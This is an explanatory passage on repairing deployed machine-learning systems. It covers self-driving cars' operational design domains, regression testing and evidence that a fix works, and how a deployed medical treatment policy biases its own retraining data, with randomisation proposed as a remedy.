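The quickest repair is to narrow the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system may drive. Waymo did this within hours of the April flood. This reduces service, and it works only if the company can predict where the danger will be. Restrictions based on weather forecasts will miss some sudden downpours. A fleet that avoids closed lanes also stops gaining driverless experience with them, although supervised tests can provide some experience.

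A lasting repair normally needs new data. Besides its Critic's findings, Waymo uses reports from riders and local communities, and it labels the relevant recordings automatically before retraining. However, real examples are few. If a developer added 11 closed-lane events to a million ordinary examples and wanted them to make up 1% of the training signal, each event would need about 900 times the weight of an ordinary example. The model could then memorise those 11 closures without learning to recognise the next one. Simulated variations on each event would help to the extent that they resemble real roadworks.

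Retraining can also break something that worked. Suppose a company has fixed 200 faults, and a new version has an independent 1% chance of bringing back each one. The chance that at least one returns is $1-0.99^{200}$, or about 87%. Developers can keep a test for every past fault and run all the tests before each release. The release that caused the school-bus fault changed predictions, but the error appeared in a different feature. Such tests would have caught it only if they had already included buses that stay stopped for a long time.

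A repair may create the opposite error. For example, the car might now slow sharply for cones that do not close its lane, endangering fast traffic behind it. Developers should therefore test open lanes beside roadworks as well as closed ones.

Confirming that a repair works takes time. The autumn events came at a rate of 11 in 40 days. By the rule of three, 11 days without an event, at the same level of driving, would be reasonable evidence that the rate had fallen at all, and about 109 such days would be needed to show that it had fallen by nine tenths. These figures are optimistic because they treat events as independent, when several cars can drive into the same roadworks on one day. A quiet month may only mean that there were few confusing closures.

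### How a treatment policy alters its own training data

Medical policies also need repairs as patients, drugs and equipment change. But once a policy is in use, hospital records no longer show what clinicians would have done without it.

Suppose a blood marker identifies patients who need a certain drug. Before the policy's release, clinicians gave the drug to half of the patients with the marker. Of these patients, 10% of those treated died, compared with 40% of those untreated. The policy learned from these outcomes and now gives the drug to everyone with the marker, so new records contain no untreated patients with the marker.

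A model retrained only on the new records has no data on how patients with the sign fare without the drug. It may estimate this from untreated patients without the sign, of whom only 5% die. The drug would then appear to double mortality, although it actually reduces mortality from 40% to 10% among patients with the sign. The new policy would withdraw the drug, and deaths among these patients would rise to 40%.

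Conservative offline methods would make this change less likely, since the new records contain no cases in which the drug was withheld. For the same reason, they would keep recommending the drug if a better treatment later made it unnecessary. Keeping the old records in the training set also protects against the error, but those records become less relevant every year.

A deployed policy also changes the benchmark used to evaluate it. If clinicians accept 90% of its advice, a new version that closely resembles it will match most recorded treatments. The effective sample size for evaluating the new version will be large, even though the records contain little evidence about alternatives. Clinicians who have worked with the policy for years may also choose similar doses when they decide alone, so their agreement with it becomes weaker evidence that it is right.

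Where informed clinicians are undecided, a hospital could preserve some variety in treatment by randomising a small share of decisions, with ethical approval and patients' consent. Suppose 1,000 patients a year have a reading near 200, and the policy would give them all 4 units. If the hospital assigned 10% of them at random to 2 units, it could compare the outcomes of about 100 patients a year directly with those of the other 900. It would also know the exact probability of each dose, which is required for importance sampling, and clinicians' unrecorded impressions of a patient could not influence the assignment.

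Clinicians would still be free to overrule the assigned dose, but the analysis should go by the dose assigned, as in a trial. For each assignment, the hospital should store the probability and the policy version used, because different versions assign doses by different rules.
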